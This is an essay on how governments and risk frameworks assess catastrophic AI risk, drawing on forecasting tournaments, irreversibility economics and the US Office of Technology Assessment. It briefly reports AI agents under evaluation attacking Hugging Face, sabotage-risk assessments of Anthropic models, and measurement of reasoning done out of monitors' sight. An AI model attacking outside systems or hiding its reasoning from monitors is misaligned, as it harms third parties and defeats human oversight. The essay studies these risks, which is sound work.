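Kolt observes that AI capabilities often surprise even their developers, so the harms may be surprising too. Companies have little reason to prepare, because they are racing one another and would bear only a fraction of the harm from a disaster. That leaves the job to governments, but lawmakers tend to overlook extreme events, and conventional risk analysis leads them to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to quantify. Kolt concludes that most European and American proposals target immediate harms and either ignore catastrophic tail risks or leave serious gaps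 in addressing them.

The point about risk analysis is the same as the one about the official's blank cell, but on a larger scale. Kolt supports it mostly with the work of other legal scholars, some of whom also blame causes unrelated to measurement. Michael Livermore, for instance, points to two problems that better probability estimates wouldn't fix: catastrophic risks often cut across agencies without clearly belonging to any, and elected governments tend to give long-term risks low priority.

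Kolt's reading of the proposals was largely fair when he made it. He used a November 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act, which didn't require providers of general-purpose systems to report serious incidents. A provider could also avoid the rules for high-risk systems by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 closes some of these gaps by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

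Kolt's charge of neglect does not fit the NIST framework, under which organisations should stop development where catastrophic risks are present. But this instruction is voluntary and has no threshold, so it could well count as one of the gaps he describes.

The "black swan" label also covers too much. One of Kolt's examples is the COVID-19 pandemic, though he acknowledges that Taleb objects to calling it a black swan. Specialists had warned of such a pandemic for years, so a missing forecast can't explain the lack of preparation. Another example, AI-generated text that makes politics more polarised, is a gradual and fairly likely harm. A government that overlooks it may be making a different mistake from ignoring unlikely events.

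As a remedy, Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to worst cases. He rejects the form of the precautionary principle that puts safety above everything else, because failing to use a technology can also do harm. He is more sympathetic to the maximin rule, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sums up as "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Sunstein considers the rule a poor guide in general but useful where nobody can assign probabilities. US environmental reviews once had a loosely similar worst-case rule.

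Maximin would at least stop the official from ignoring the pathogen because of a blank cell, but it may not settle her decision. The worst case is a designed pandemic if she approves the model, and a natural pandemic that the model could have helped to treat if she refuses it. If each would kill a million people, the rule ranks the two choices equally. Anyone can also reverse a ranking by imagining a worse outcome, however far-fetched.

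### The dispute over probability estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to putting any figure for AI extinction in the cell. In their essay, they argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, and they consider three ways to estimate them. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use theory and observation, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which they see as guesswork expressed as a number.

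A good forecasting record doesn't solve this, because errors about rare events barely affect the usual accuracy scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Each of her forecasts is too high by a factor of 100. But there is a 99% chance that none of the disasters happens, and then her average squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is 0.0001, close to the perfect score of 0.

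Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do. They don't think a guess is enough, especially when the restriction is burdensome. They still favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives them some support. Karger and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events over shorter periods, and paid them to make forecasts and try to persuade one another. The two groups remained far apart on AI:

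| Median estimate, by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimated probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to close the gap. One explanation is that people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. Another is that superforecasters rely on past frequencies, which work well for elections but don't exist for extinction.

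In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk at length. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In a second follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Accuracy on the short-term questions didn't predict whether someone gave a high or low estimate of existential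 risk.

So there is no good reason to treat the superforecasters' lower figure as the safe default, or to adopt the experts' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also gives the official a reason to write "unknown" rather than "rare", because evidence that can't support "3%" can't support a vaguer probability estimate like "rare" either.

An unknown probability doesn't always prevent a decision. The official can work out how likely the pandemic would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose that screening the model's users costs $1 million a year and would prevent a pandemic that kills a million people. At $8 million per life, the deaths alone would be a loss of $8 trillion, so screening is worth its cost if the yearly chance of the pandemic is above 1 in 8 million. If screening would stop only one such pandemic in ten, the threshold is 1 in 800,000. Many people who disagree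 about the probability could still agree that it is higher than that.

If the model's medical uses would save 1,000 lives a year, refusing it altogether makes sense only if the yearly chance of the pandemic is above 1 in 1,000, so the dispute over that chance matters a great deal here. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice fairly well, since the measure that sacrifices little is justified under most estimates and refusal is not.

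### When a mere possibility deserves attention

The official can't make even this calculation for every disaster someone might imagine. In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests four things to look for when deciding which possibilities to take seriously if nobody can estimate their probability.

A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. Unknown risks don't cancel out when people introduce a foreign species of earthworm, because that brings far more uncertainty than leaving the worms where they are.

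Unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried. Some physicists once feared that a powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They dismissed this fear because particles from space had long been striking the planet with at least as much energy, so the collisions were not really new.

A possible harm is less worrying if it can't spread or last. A chemically stable pesticide that spreads around the world isn't limited in either way.

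Complex systems such as ecosystems and the atmosphere can react to interference in ways nobody can predict, and may not return to their earlier state. Hansson thinks this justifies extra caution even when nobody can say specifically what would go wrong.

The pathogen meets these criteria fairly well. A contagious disease can spread across the world, and it interferes with both human biology and society. The risk is also at least partly new. Nature produces new pathogens all the time, which is some reassurance, but evolution doesn't select them for how many people they kill, and a malicious designer might.

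Asymmetry is less clear, because the model might also help prevent a pandemic. The two possibilities don't automatically cancel out as they do for the bridge, because a biologist can examine how each would come about. She might find, for example, that vaccine developers already have tools nearly as good, while the model would remove an attacker's main obstacle. That would be a reason for concern even without a probability estimate.

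Hansson's tests require judgment, and they may flag too much. Almost any powerful general-purpose model is new, has no clear geographical limits and affects complex social systems. An official who applied the tests to a hundred such models might flag most of them and still not know where to start. But the tests would filter out far-fetched scenarios, such as a bridge causing a nuclear war, and a lack of past cases doesn't count against a hazard.

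## How a one-time assessment misses capability jumps and irreversible steps

Even if the health ministry official lists the pathogen and rates it sensibly, her answers describe one use of one model on the day she fills in the form. Even accurate answers may be badly wrong a year later if a more capable model has replaced the one she assessed or the developer has done something it can't undo.

### The OECD's GPT-3 example

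A worked example in the OECD framework shows how a one-time assessment can become outdated. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write text for almost any purpose, so the OECD described it in one use, a creative writing application. The OECD judged that a disruption would not affect essential services, that deployment was narrow and that the system had low autonomy.

All three were reasonable. If a story-writing tool fails, the writer can wait or carry on without it. The OECD rated the system as a prototype that had been demonstrated in a real setting, which suggests it had few users. GPT-3 wrote only when a person asked it to, and that person decided what to do with the text. The OECD also noted possible effects on free elections and freedom of thought, and left open whether the system would replace workers.

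A 2021 survey also provided evidence for describing applications rather than general models. In it, 151 people fully classified one of seven AI systems. They agreed more about specific systems, such as a credit-scoring tool, than about general ones, such as a voice assistant. An average of only 56% gave the same answer about how autonomous a system was.

But the answers soon no longer described language models in general. In November 2022, nine months after the OECD published them, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. It ran on a successor to GPT-3, and "narrow" was clearly no longer an accurate description of its deployment. "Low autonomy" remained accurate for longer, because the early ChatGPT also only replied to messages.

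By late 2026, that answer no longer fits the strongest models, which can carry out long software tasks on their own. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and that it meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. An attacker might be able to use such a model to shut down a hospital network, so essential services could now be affected too.

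Yet if a company built a story-writing tool with GPT-6 Astra today, an official could correctly give the same three answers as in 2022. The tool would not affect essential services if it failed, might have few users, and would write only on request. Updating the example would not solve the problem, because the answers don't cover the model that creates the hazard.

### Hazards outside the application

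If 500 companies build products with the protein-design model, such as a tool for making better detergents, each can truthfully report a narrow and harmless use. Someone who wants to make a pathogen would look for access to the model itself, which none of the 500 assessments covers. The International Science Council says that assessors should distinguish issues that arise in developing a platform from those in specific applications, but its table mixes questions about both without marking which are which.

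The hazard may also come from the model's successor. If the developer later replaces the model but keeps the name, the official's description of its users, purpose and data format may still be accurate. She would then have no reason to reopen the file, even if the new model can design a working pathogen and the old one couldn't.

In a 2025 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an outside assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that its finding of very low risk also applied to future models within a specified scope. Specifying a scope is better than not mentioning future models, because it makes clear that a model outside the scope needs a new assessment. But this approach works only if the scope is narrow enough to exclude a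 dangerous jump in capability.

A model can also do harm before anyone outside the developer uses it. NIST's instruction to stop covers development, but the OECD asks whether deployment is a pilot, narrow, broad or widespread, and the Council asks a similar question. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An official who judged the system by its breadth of deployment would have rated its possible impact as small, because it was still under evaluation.

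### How predictable are capability gains?

The Council's question about predicting capability jumps is a good one, because a one-time assessment would be less of a problem if the official could predict what the next models will be able to do.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported that some skills appeared suddenly as models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) attributed much of this suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement.

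Newer evidence is mostly about the pace of progress. A common measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs, and most of the tasks involve software. The figures below come from CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* for the first model and from Understanding AI for the others:

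| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is 1,200 times the first. A steady trend would still have been a fairly good guide for part of this period. METR had predicted that the horizon would double every seven months, and CivAI found that several leading 2025 models were only one to three months ahead of that prediction.

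However, the estimated pace depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold at the slower rate and 6.9-fold at the faster one. Even the larger set had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and since May METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

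Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines predicted best across those three, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Someone who had extended the older line in the summer of 2024 would have missed both the jump and the faster pace.

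Several other accelerating curves fitted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. It also warned that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so the official shouldn't assume that protein design has sped up by the same amount.

Progress may since have accelerated further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed more than eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.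 Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Forecasters have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts gave the actual results on three language-model tests chances of 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters gave them only 9%, 7% and 20%. A later group did better, and its combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The test most relevant to serious harm, the hacking test Cybench, was the main exception, and Epoch AI found that the median forecast for it was 20 percentage points too low.

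Scaling laws don't help an outside assessor much either, because using them requires knowing how much computing power went into training a model, and developers often keep this secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public data on 62 AI systems and found both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven. None of the sample's closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. Of the 71 main quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect most of them.

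A jump in a single ability can be even harder to foresee. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, which matters because people often monitor models by reading that reasoning. The horizon was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and the trend suggested about 25 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then found that GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models. Because the tests contained so few long problems, this estimate relies on assuming the model would fail a number of hypothetical longer ones.

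An official can reasonably expect next year's models to be much better, and can roughly estimate the average gain. But she can't confidently predict which dangerous ability will arrive in which model, which she would need to know to approve a successor in advance.

### Why irreversible steps deserve more caution

Uncertainty about future models matters most when a decision can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between preserving and developing a natural area in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If new information may arrive later, preserving the area has an extra benefit, because the owner can still develop it after learning more. This benefit, which economists call option value, exists even for someone who is neutral about risk. Claude Henry (1974) showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that decision-makers who replace an uncertain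 future with its average take irreversible steps too readily.

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 units, but there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes 2,000 units of harm. The developer can release it now, or lose 2 units by waiting and learn for certain whether it is dangerous. If a release is reversible, the developer can also recall a dangerous model before it causes any harm, losing the benefit and a further 5 units.

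| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no recall possible | 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 | −10 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.99 × 10 − 2 | 7.9 |
| Release now, with recall if dangerous | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 | 9.85 |

The model, the probability and the harm are the same in all three rows. If recall is possible, releasing now is slightly better than waiting, and if it isn't, releasing now is by far the worst choice. An assessor who records only severity and probability could not tell these cases apart.

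Waiting can be better even when an ordinary cost-benefit test favours release. If the chance of danger is 0.3%, an irreversible release has an expected value of 10 − 6 = 4, which looks like a good reason to go ahead. But waiting is worth about 8. In general, if *B* is the benefit, *p* the chance of danger, *H* the harm and *c* the cost of waiting, then waiting beats an irreversible release when

*p*(*H* − *B*) > *c*

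With the numbers above, this holds for any chance above about 0.1%. Release passes the cost-benefit test for chances up to 0.5%, so when the chance is between those two figures, an assessor who compares only benefits with expected harm would approve a release that the developer should delay.

The argument depends on the developer learning something during the wait. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, waiting and then releasing whatever passes is worth about −2, which is worse than never releasing. The test has to catch about 60% of them for the plan to break even. The growing difficulty of measuring capabilities is therefore a serious problem, because a developer may delay a release and learn too little to justify the wait.

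Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the protein-design model would lead to a new medicine, some patients may die while the developer runs its tests. Those deaths count as harm from waiting, and enough harm would justify an immediate release. Waiting may also prevent little harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer can offer a model as an online service or publish the weights for anyone to download. A service is fairly close to the last row of the table, because the developer can close accounts, add safeguards or shut the model down. Publishing the weights is close to the first row, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

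Publication can still be the right choice. Independent researchers can study published weights, and hospitals can run the model without sending patient data to another company. If these advantages raised the benefit from 10 to 30, immediate publication would be worth 30 − 20 = 10, about the same as the online service. For a model with no realistic route to catastrophe, they could easily make publication the better option.

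The developer could also run the model as a service first and publish the weights later if no danger appears. Users would get most of the benefit in the meantime, so they would lose less than if the developer withheld the model altogether.

An online service is only partly reversible. Shutting down the protein-design model would not delete a pathogen design that a user had already saved, or weights that a thief had copied. The expected value of 9.85 in the table holds only if the developer always notices the danger in time. If the chance of noticing in time is 50%, the expected value falls to slightly below zero. An assessor should therefore find out how the developer would detect misuse, as well as whether it can shut the service down.

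The broad frameworks don't draw the official's attention to this choice. The Council and the OECD ask whether a model is open-source or proprietary, but they treat this as a technical characteristic, alongside the model's type. Canada's definitions of its impact levels mention irreversible effects, but only those of individual administrative decisions. The official could correctly record "open-source" without considering that publication can't be undone.

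### When a review comes too late

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that nobody intended them to be applied only once. NIST expects continued monitoring and periodic reviews, the OECD accepts that a system's classification may change, and the Council calls its framework "adaptive and evolving". The Council also warns that some properties may become apparent only after release.

This is a good answer for most systems. If the ministry's appointment-booking software treats some patients unfairly, a review next year can find the fault. The delay harms those patients, but the ministry can still correct the software.

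A review can prevent a catastrophe only if someone notices the new ability, measures it and acts on the result before the irreversible step. A fixed schedule makes this unlikely when models change quickly. If reviews are yearly, a jump that occurs at a random time goes unreviewed for six months on average. According to Epoch AI's list of models that set new records on its capability index, an official who checked the leading model in mid-June 2025 and again in mid-June 2026 would have seen OpenAI's o3-pro and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and missed seven record-setting models in between.

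METR says measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it can't promise to cover every notable release. Its page on time horizons listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models it had not yet measured.

Even a very fast review can be too late for published weights. Epoch AI dates the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, to 24 April 2026, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it the same month. After such an evaluation, a government can warn hospitals or software companies to prepare, but it can't get the weights back. Only a review before publication could have stopped them from spreading. Likewise, a review before release would come too late for a model that does harm during the developer's own tests.

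A timely review can also be wrong. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research. More frequent reviews by officials would not necessarily have caught this omission, because Anthropic knows its own models better than any ministry could.

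Tying reviews to events as well as dates works better. The events could include a new model, a large gain on a relevant test, access to laboratory equipment or a plan to publish weights. Some developers already use capability thresholds this way. Reviewing every AI system at every such event would be very expensive, but few systems have a plausible route to mass death. The official could keep the yearly review for the booking software and have her approval of the protein-design model lapse if the developer replaces the model or decides to publish its weights.

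## How technology assessment offices treated catastrophic risk

The ministry official has a few days to answer a fixed set of questions on a form. Since the 1970s, parliaments have also assessed technology by giving one question at a time to an office of specialists, who study it for months. These offices have looked at effects as varied as those on the official's checklist, so their work offers a rough test of the checklist format. If lists cause assessments to leave out severity, assessors who work without a standard list should treat catastrophes better.

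### The US Office of Technology Assessment

The best-known of these offices is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave it the basic function of providing early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. A strict reading of "probable" would exclude a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance. But Congress also declared it essential to anticipate the consequences of technology "to the fullest extent possible", and in practice the Office considered unlikely events too.

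The Act mentions physical, biological, economic, social and political effects, but it has no list of questions that every study must answer. The Act let the chair of any congressional committee request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The Office's director and its governing board could also start one. The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party.

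The Office's staff worked with outside consultants and contractors, held workshops and sent their assessments out for peer review. They gave Congress several policy options. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*, the Office had about 200 people and produced nearly 750 full assessments, background papers and other documents over 23 years.

### Four nuclear attacks

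In the mid-1970s, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office to check the Pentagon's surprisingly low estimates of how many people a limited nuclear war would kill. Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* reports that the Office found some of the Pentagon's assumptions unreasonable. The committee later credited this work with substantially improving the Pentagon's analyses and asked for a fuller study.

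In that study, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment did not estimate how likely a nuclear war was. It started from the premise that one was possible, and described what four kinds of attack would do to civilians in the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Attack | Estimated deaths in the first weeks |
|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million |
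| Oil refineries, with ten missiles or bombers | About 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviet citizens |
| Missile silos, and in some versions bomber and submarine bases | More than 1 million in either country, and up to 20 million Americans |
| A wide range of military and economic targets | 70 to 160 million Americans, or 20% to 40% of the Soviet population |

All four attacks would get the top severity level on the US military's safety scale, because that level starts at a single death. The highest estimate in the table is about 700 times the lowest.

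The Office left out the probability of war, so it avoided the mistake of the ministry official, who wrote "unlikely" and stopped thinking about the harm. The senators had already decided that nuclear war deserved a study, so a low probability could not lower its priority.

The Office also handled missing numbers differently. Its first finding was that the effects nobody can calculate are at least as important as those that analysts try to calculate. For example, military planners counted blast damage but discounted fire damage, because fires depend on the weather and on building construction. This was sensible for planners who wanted to be sure of destroying a target, but it made estimates of civilian deaths too low.

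The Office sorted uncertain effects by what it did not know about them. It could calculate deaths from blast, although the result depended on assumptions about the time of day and where people were. A shortage of medical care would certainly occur, but nobody could say how many people it would kill. Both the likelihood and the size of major epidemics, political disintegration and irreversible ecological change were unknown. The Office described these possibilities in words and included them among its main results.

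The Office gave the most thought to economic collapse. Survivors of the largest attack would at first live off food, fuel and spare parts from before the war. Recovery could begin if they raised production to the level of consumption before these stocks ran out. Otherwise, each year would be worse than the one before. The Office could not predict which would happen, and wrote, "Nobody knows how to estimate the likelihood that industrial civilization might collapse".

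The Office commissioned a story by Nan Randall about life in Charlottesville, Virginia, after a nuclear war that does not damage the city directly. The story isn't evidence, and the Office called it informed speculation. But the senators had asked for something more comprehensible than abstract measures of military power, and a story probably meets that request better than a checklist score of 5 out of 5.

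### Software that has to work the first time

In 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Congress later instructed the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether the project was feasible and could survive an attack, and specifically to analyse its software.

In its report, *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a "significant probability" of a catastrophic failure the first time anyone used the system in a real war. It explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously, and defined a catastrophic failure, admittedly arbitrarily, as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. The argument went roughly as follows:

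1. Large software systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, become highly dependable only after long use, during which engineers find and fix the faults.
2. A missile defence would get no such practice, because its first real battle would presumably be its last.
3. Tests could not fully replace this experience, because nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack. The system might not even pass the more realistic of the possible tests.
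4. Software engineering was improving too slowly to change this in the foreseeable future.

The Pentagon organisation that ran the project disagreed, saying that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. It also pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without testing the complete systems. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a full test before every deployment, but it is less convincing about missile defence, which the Office considered significantly different from Aegis and other existing systems.

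The Office had no failure rate to work from, so it based its judgment on how software becomes reliable and whether this software could go through the same process. The ministry official could reason similarly about the safeguards on her protein-design model by finding out whether anyone has tested them against people really trying to get around them.

The Office's judgment also concerns a conditional probability, the chance that the defence fails if a war starts. Suppose the yearly chance of war is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the defence then fails is 20%. The chance of both in a given year is 1 in 5,000, which an official might rate "rare". But a president deciding whether to rely on the defence in a crisis needs to know the 20% figure.

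The software finding attracted the most attention, but another finding described a more direct route to catastrophe. If both superpowers had similar defences in space, each might have a strong reason to attack the other's defences first. The Office found that the project's own analysts had not seriously studied this situation, because they assumed that American technology would stay ahead.

The Office gave Congress a classified version of the report in August 1987, then negotiated with the Defense Department over an unclassified version until the end of March 1988. The department refused to clear the last three chapters, which were about ways to defeat the system. The Office printed their tables of contents and a summary of their conclusions, and complained that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

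### Catastrophes the Office missed

Both studies are about a catastrophe that everyone in Congress already knew of, so they are a favourable sample of the Office's work. They show that the Office could produce a good analysis of a disaster once a committee had identified it, but they are much weaker evidence that it would have noticed a disaster no committee had thought of.

The Office's study of nuclear war has a large gap. Its summary mentions fires, and deaths from hunger and cold in the following winter, but not a change in the climate from smoke. In 1982, three years after the study came out, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from a nuclear war's fires could block much of the sunlight. Later research suggested that the resulting cold could ruin harvests even in countries far from the fighting.

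Hardly anyone had considered the idea in 1979, so it would be harsh to call this negligence. The Office had also warned that irreversible ecological change was possible and that its likelihood and size were unknown. A checklist question on ecological damage would probably have done no better.

In one place, the Office of Technology Assessment made a danger look smaller by saying that a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report may have been more alarmist about the ozone layer than newer research supported. The office kept the Academy's broader conclusion that nobody could rule out serious ecological damage, so this looks like an honest correction based on the evidence of the time.

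The Office did leave one hazard out of its results for lack of data. It tried to describe what a small nuclear weapon would do in a large city if, for example, terrorists set it off, but gave up because it could not work out the effects from what was known about military weapons. This gap is like the ministry official's blank cell, except that the Office told its readers about it and explained the reason.

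### Closure and successors

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. Congress then stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which was due to close on 30 September 1995 (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) describes the saving as "largely symbolic". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* also gives political symbolism as by far the main reason for the closure, and notes that several votes on saving the Office were close.

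Some critics thought the Office was biased. According to the history website Bunk, the reporter Donald Lambro argued in a 1980 book that the Office often focused on issues that Senator Edward Kennedy and other liberals championed, and that its work was often shoddy and often ignored. But Leary wrote that the Office was widely praised for its impartiality, and its critics included the Democratic senator Harry Reid.

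There is little evidence that Congress closed the Office to punish it for unwelcome findings about catastrophes. Supporters of missile defence attacked the press coverage of the software finding in 1988, but the closure came seven years later, and Congress's wish to show voters a budget cut explains it well enough. Other assessors could still conclude that good work on catastrophes doesn't protect an office whose client can abolish it in a single budget.

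The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took over part of the job. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, or about one a year, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020). In 2019 it set up a science and technology office and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140.

European parliaments have kept technology assessment offices. In the European Parliament, a panel of members known as STOA selects the studies, and a committee of the German parliament decides what its assessment office, TAB, will examine. The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands has more freedom to set its own programme. In each case, whether specialists spend a year studying extreme AI risk depends less on their methods than on whether the people who set the agenda want such a study.

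### Lists from the same period

Some American assessors in the early 1970s used more standardised methods. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote a seven-volume method, *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, for the White House's science office. One volume (O'Neill, 1971) applied the method to computer networks, and another covered car emissions. MITRE divided an assessment into seven steps, which included defining the task, identifying the areas a technology might affect and considering possible responses. *Generating Social Impact Scenarios, a Key Step in Making Technology Assessment Studies* (1972), by MITRE's Martin Jones, emphasised writing scenarios of what a technology might do to society. Steps like these set the order of the work, but the assessor still has to think of the possible disasters.

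The Leopold matrix is much closer to the official's checklist. *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) sets out the matrix, which was designed at the US Geological Survey to help federal agencies write environmental impact statements. The National Environmental Policy Act had recently made these statements compulsory for major federal projects that significantly affect the environment.

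The matrix lists 100 possible actions along one side, such as building highways and bridges, and 88 features of the environment along the other, such as erosion. This gives 8,800 boxes, about 120 times the number of criteria the International Science Council has, though a typical project would need only 25 to 50 boxes. The assessor draws a diagonal line through each box where an action might have a significant effect, then gives the most important boxes two scores from 1 to 10. The upper left score is for magnitude, the scale of the effect, and the lower right score is for importance, how much the effect matters.

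Leopold and colleagues added an instruction that controls that make an accident less likely should lower its magnitude score but not its importance, so that importance still reflects how severe the accident would be.

Suppose an oil pipeline will pass a reservoir that supplies a city. A leak would be disastrous, so the box gets 10 for importance. Better valves might cut the magnitude from 6 to 2 by making a leak less likely, but the 10 stays in the box. Multiplying the scores, as people do in a risk matrix, would give 20, the same as for an ordinary effect with a magnitude of 4 and an importance of 5.

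Leopold and colleagues did not combine the scores. They warned that no two boxes in a matrix are "precisely equatable", and suggested circling any box with an exceptionally high number. They also said that obviously trivial issues should not dilute the written discussion. However, they labelled the margins "computations" so that others could devise their own rating methods, and anyone who added up the boxes there would dilute the high scores, as additive scoring does.

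The matrix has other weaknesses. Importance scores stop at 10, so an assessor might give the same score to a leak that poisons a village's water and one that poisons a large city's. Leopold and colleagues also wanted a detailed discussion of any action with many marked boxes, whatever the scores, so thirty small effects could get more space than one grave effect.

Even so, the matrix is some evidence against blaming the list format itself. It is far longer than any of the AI frameworks, yet someone who follows its instructions can still see that an unlikely accident would be terrible. The environmental guidelines of the time also required agencies to discuss irreversible commitments of resources, which is more than the AI frameworks require on permanent harm.

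### The rule on worst cases

Environmental reviews also had a rule for the official's blank cell. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, told federal agencies what to do if they lacked important information about a project's harmful effects. They had to:

1. Admit that the information was missing.
2. Obtain it, if it was essential to the choice and the cost was not exorbitant.
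3. Failing that, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. Describe the worst case if they went ahead, and indicate how probable or improbable it was.

This rule required an agency to write about a catastrophe when data on it were missing, a gap that can push the catastrophe to the bottom of the ranking on a risk matrix.

Agencies and companies disliked the rule. In 1983, CEQ proposed applying it only above a minimum probability, but withdrew the proposal after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. CEQ then proposed a new rule, which drew 184 comments, 81 from business and industry. Most commenters favoured a change.

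When CEQ explained the final version in the Federal Register (1986), it called worst-case analysis "unproductive and ineffective" and said it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". The objection is serious because a report full of far-fetched disasters may hide the realistic ones.

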